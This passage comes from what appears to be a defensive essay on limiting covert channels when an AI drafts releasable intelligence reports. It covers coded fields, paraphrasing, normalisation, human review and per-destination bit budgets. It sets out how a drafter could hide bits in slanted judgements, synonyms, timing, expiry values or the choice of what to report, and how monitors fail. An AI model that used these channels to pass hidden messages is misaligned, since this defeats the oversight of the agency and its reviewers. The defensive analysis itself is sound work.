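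The 2 bits are only the best that Roger and Greenblatt achieved with the six hiding methods they tried in 2023, and another method might do better. Anwar and colleagues got one bit through every time with a slanted reading, but they hid only one fact in each loan summary, so their results don't show how many slants a text can hold. If a 600-character report contained five judgements that the drafter could slant independently, as many as 5 bits might get through. A position given to the metre would be worse, because all 13 bits in its spare digits would survive.

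Nobody seems to have worked out a useful upper limit on how much hidden information a paraphraser could let through. Counting the texts it might return for a given set of facts would in principle give a limit, but the number would be enormous. A fairer comparison would test the same hiding methods against both defences. The rounded message could not let through more than 3 bits, and would probably let through fewer, because several of the 2023 methods rely on an odd name, an age or a particular opening sentence, which it has no room for.

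The 370-bit figure for ordinary prose is an average for one small model's normal writing, so a drafter that wrote unusual sentences could exceed it. The same applies to the coded message with remarks, because 120 of its 140 bits are calculated at that average rate. Only the figures for coded fields and slots are maximums.

### The case for formats and the case for paraphrasing

An agency that uses a fixed format can tell an auditor exactly which values may leave the network. The auditor can check this limit without understanding how the drafter works, and the limit still holds when the agency replaces the drafter with a newer model. We can't assume the same of the 2023 paraphrasing result, because the drafter and paraphraser tested are now far out of date.

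The weakness of a format is that its designers must foresee the content. Designers can foresee a lot. A manual from the U.S. Army (2007) has well over a hundred report formats, including ones for bridges, blood shipments, stragglers and severe weather. The Army drew on existing message standards and its own units' procedures, so the list reflects long experience of what people need to report. The manual still includes the General Administrative message for everything else.

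A long list of formats also lets the drafter choose among them. The trucks could plausibly go into a spot report, an intelligence report or a track report. If nobody would object to any of the three, the choice could carry 1.6 bits of information, so the agency needs a rule for which one to use.

A paraphraser needs no list, so it could handle the bridging equipment the first time anyone saw it. An agency could also introduce one without changing any software on the low side. But a paraphraser may alter the judgements in a report, and recent evidence suggests that this happens often.

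In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. When the models were asked only to paraphrase, certainty changed in 38–64% of the scientific sentences and 24–38% of the radiology ones. When they rewrote scientific findings as news, it changed in up to 75%. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it. In one example, a radiologist had listed a lung disease among several possible explanations for something on a scan, and the paraphrase said it was the cause.

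These percentages are rough because they include slight changes and because the human annotators who checked the method often disagreed with each other. GPT-5.4-mini still matched the annotators' average view at least as well as a typical annotator did. Belem and colleagues also chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained a hedge, so text with fewer hedges might change less, but intelligence judgements are full of hedges. A rewrite that dropped one would break ODNI's rule that a tearline's judgements must be consistent with the original report.

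This change can easily occur together with the one in the loan experiment, where rewriting hid high expenses and made applicants look better, though the two may seem to go in opposite directions. A paraphraser could turn "10 to 14 trucks may be preparing to move" into "several trucks are preparing to move", which would give the reader a vaguer number and unwarranted certainty about the intention.

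Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem in these tests but did not eliminate it. Repeated paraphrasing made it worse for medical text, where Claude Haiku 4.5 increased certainty in 20% of examples after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An agency should therefore paraphrase a text once and not pass it through a chain of models. Always taking the model's most likely next word also increased distortion, so some randomness in the paraphraser's word choice helps preserve meaning. It also makes the output harder for a drafter to predict.

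Neither a format nor a paraphraser determines which events to report, so the drafter may still send a signal by not reporting one. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes a system that checks outgoing messages from AI agents, and accepts that an agent's choice of whether to send a message will always leak one bit. That is true when the agent controls its own messages, but an agency can instead have a program choose which events to report.

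### Combining the steps

The methods work better together, because coded fields can hold the foreseen facts and a short remark can hold the rest. One possible order is:

1. A program selects the events to report by a fixed rule, such as every gathering of ten or more vehicles.
2. The drafter proposes a value for each slot. If something important fits no slot, it also writes a remark of up to 200 characters.
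3. A program rounds the values and applies the tie-break rules, and a reviewer or another program compares the results with the intercept.
4. A program normalises the remark. It removes unusual characters and spacing, replaces listed synonyms with a single permitted word, and puts a marker in place of each number, location and probability.
5. A paraphraser, preferably from a different developer, rewrites the remark once without seeing the intercept.
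6. A program puts the checked numbers, locations and probability terms back, checks the remark's length and characters again, and prints the whole report from the template.
7. A person who has the intercept reviews the finished report and signs it, and the guard checks the signature and the format.

Normalisation comes before paraphrasing because it can remove a choice completely. If two drafts become identical in step 4, the paraphraser's output cannot depend on which one the drafter wrote. The markers also protect the facts, since a paraphraser that isn't given the number 14 cannot change it to 40. Human review comes last because the paraphraser may introduce errors. If the remark fails review, the reviewer should strike it out and release the rest, so that a dispute over one sentence doesn't delay the warning.

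Metere's monitor also normalises text before it rephrases it. The first stage strips invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters and puts structured data in a standard order, so that later stages work on clean text. Scanners then search for passwords and encoded data, and another stage tidies spaces and punctuation. The monitor next changes the wording, using either a set of rules that converts synonyms, contractions, and active and passive sentences to a single form, or a language model that rephrases the whole message under a fixed prompt. Finally, it controls the timing and number of messages.

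In Metere's tests, the rules removed all the information from four codes based on word choice and grammar. This is encouraging, but Metere works for the vendor, Enclawed, and the benchmark used the paper's own codes. It also didn't test the model rephraser, which Metere considers stronger because it discards phrasing that no rule lists. The model is plausibly stronger against unusual phrasing, but not against every signal. In the loan experiment, the choice between "job" and "employment" partly survived a mild paraphrase, and a rule that always printed "employment" would have erased it. Metere treats the rules and the model as alternatives, but for a released report it makes more sense to use both, with the rules first.

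An agency would also need to change two of the monitor's settings. If the rephrasing model is unavailable, the monitor sends the original text. That keeps an ordinary business running, but an agency should hold back the remark and send only the slots. By default, the rewriting stages only log the changes they would make, without applying them. In the tests with this setting, a code carried by the choice of synonyms set off an alert every time but still reached the receiver intact.

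Paraphrasing every remark, even those that look innocent, works better than paraphrasing only the ones a detector flags. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) hid messages in the synonyms of 104 texts. When they rewrote every text, the receiver failed to recover the full message in 103 cases. When they rewrote only the texts flagged by a detector set to avoid false alarms, the receiver failed in one. A more sensitive setting gave better protection but also altered 35 of 104 clean texts. At that rate, and with remarks of only 200 characters, an agency may as well rewrite them all.

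Dimgba and Williams note that a receiver who can't recover a complete message may still recover part of it, so some information may have got through even in the 103 successes. In a smaller test, they also let an attacker switch between hiding methods. The attacker recovered more bits, but the gains were not statistically significant. Random variation in the rewriting gave no lasting advantage in that test, but the detector still decided which texts to rewrite, so the result is only weak evidence about randomness when the agency rewrites everything.

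With all seven steps in place, the rounded fields can carry at most 3 bits. The paraphrased remark might carry up to 2 bits, judging by the 2023 tests, and the choice of whether to add one can carry 1 more. The total is about 6 bits, compared with 140 when the drafter writes the remarks and nobody rewrites them. Only the fields have a guaranteed limit, so a slanted remark could exceed the estimate.

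The human reviewer is the main defence against that. A 200-character remark is short enough to check word by word, and the reviewer can ask what in the intercept supports each evaluation. These checks will not settle cases where two opposite readings are both reasonable. In those cases, the reviewer could make the judgement from the intercept before seeing the drafter's version, and the agency could release the reviewer's judgement, so that the drafter's choice has no effect on the report.

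The agency should also track the total number of suspected hidden bits sent to each destination over time. Metere's monitor keeps a running budget of these bits for each destination and can delay or block messages once it is used up. At 6 bits per report, a budget of 60 would allow ten reports to one unit. If the eleventh warned of an ambush, blocking it could lead to deaths, so for released intelligence it would be better to respond to a used-up budget with a closer audit.

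### Which products suit which route

Warnings and sightings suit coded fields or slots best. They are short and urgent, and people have long standardised them. American soldiers learn to report the size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment of what they see. The truck template had no slot for equipment. A designer who started from the soldiers' list would probably have included one, and the report would then have kept the bridging equipment if the permitted values included it.

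Some existing forms are close to what an agency would need. The Army Study Guide website has an unofficial copy of the Army's form for tracking aircraft, vessels and ground units. Its identification line accepts only "friendly", "unknown" or "hostile", so it can carry at most about 1.6 bits. The position can be a six-digit grid reference, which matches the precision the intercept supports.

The directive on tearlines similarly limits national terrorism alerts to two levels, "elevated" and "imminent". An elevated alert can be general about the time and target, while an imminent one must concern a specific and impending threat or an attack in progress. Agencies that write tearlines for these alerts must also recommend how long the content applies, if they know. A truck warning could have an expiry time too, but a program should set it, for example six hours after the sighting, because a drafter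 who could choose any whole number of hours from 1 to 24 could encode 4.6 bits in the expiry time alone.

A warning should go out as soon as someone has checked its slots. The remark can follow once it has been through the paraphraser and the reviewer, even if that takes another hour. If the remark would change what the patrol does, as a mention of the bridging equipment might, a person should write it immediately from the intercept.

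A slot-filled template with one sentence per event suits periodic summaries. The main risk comes from choosing the events, so a program should list every event that meets the threshold, in chronological order. Six events at up to 3 bits each could still carry 18 bits, so it is worth removing the remaining choices by rounding values from the best estimate in the record. A short paraphrased comment at the end could cover anything the slots missed.

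Unlike a warning, a summary can also go out on a fixed schedule. If it goes out at 0800 every day, even when there is nothing to report, its timing carries no information. Metere found that rounding the sending times of messages left about a fifth of a timing signal intact, while releasing them at a constant rate removed the signal.

Argued assessments need prose, but an agency can still have a program supply the probability terms with their ranges, and can paraphrase the rest. For a page of 3,000 characters, the 2023 rate gives about 9 bits, against about 1,800 for unrewritten prose. But an assessment contains more judgements than any other product, and a drafter could slant each of them, so the 9 bits are a less reliable guide here than for a factual report.

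There is usually more time for an assessment, however. The tearline requirement exempts finished all-source products, so readers on a lower network may have to request a releasable version, and the originator generally has a week to respond. In that week, an analyst could write the version from the evidence without reading the AI draft, since anyone who reads the draft first may adopt its slant. If there are too few analysts for that, they should at least write the key judgements themselves and leave only the background to the model and the paraphraser.
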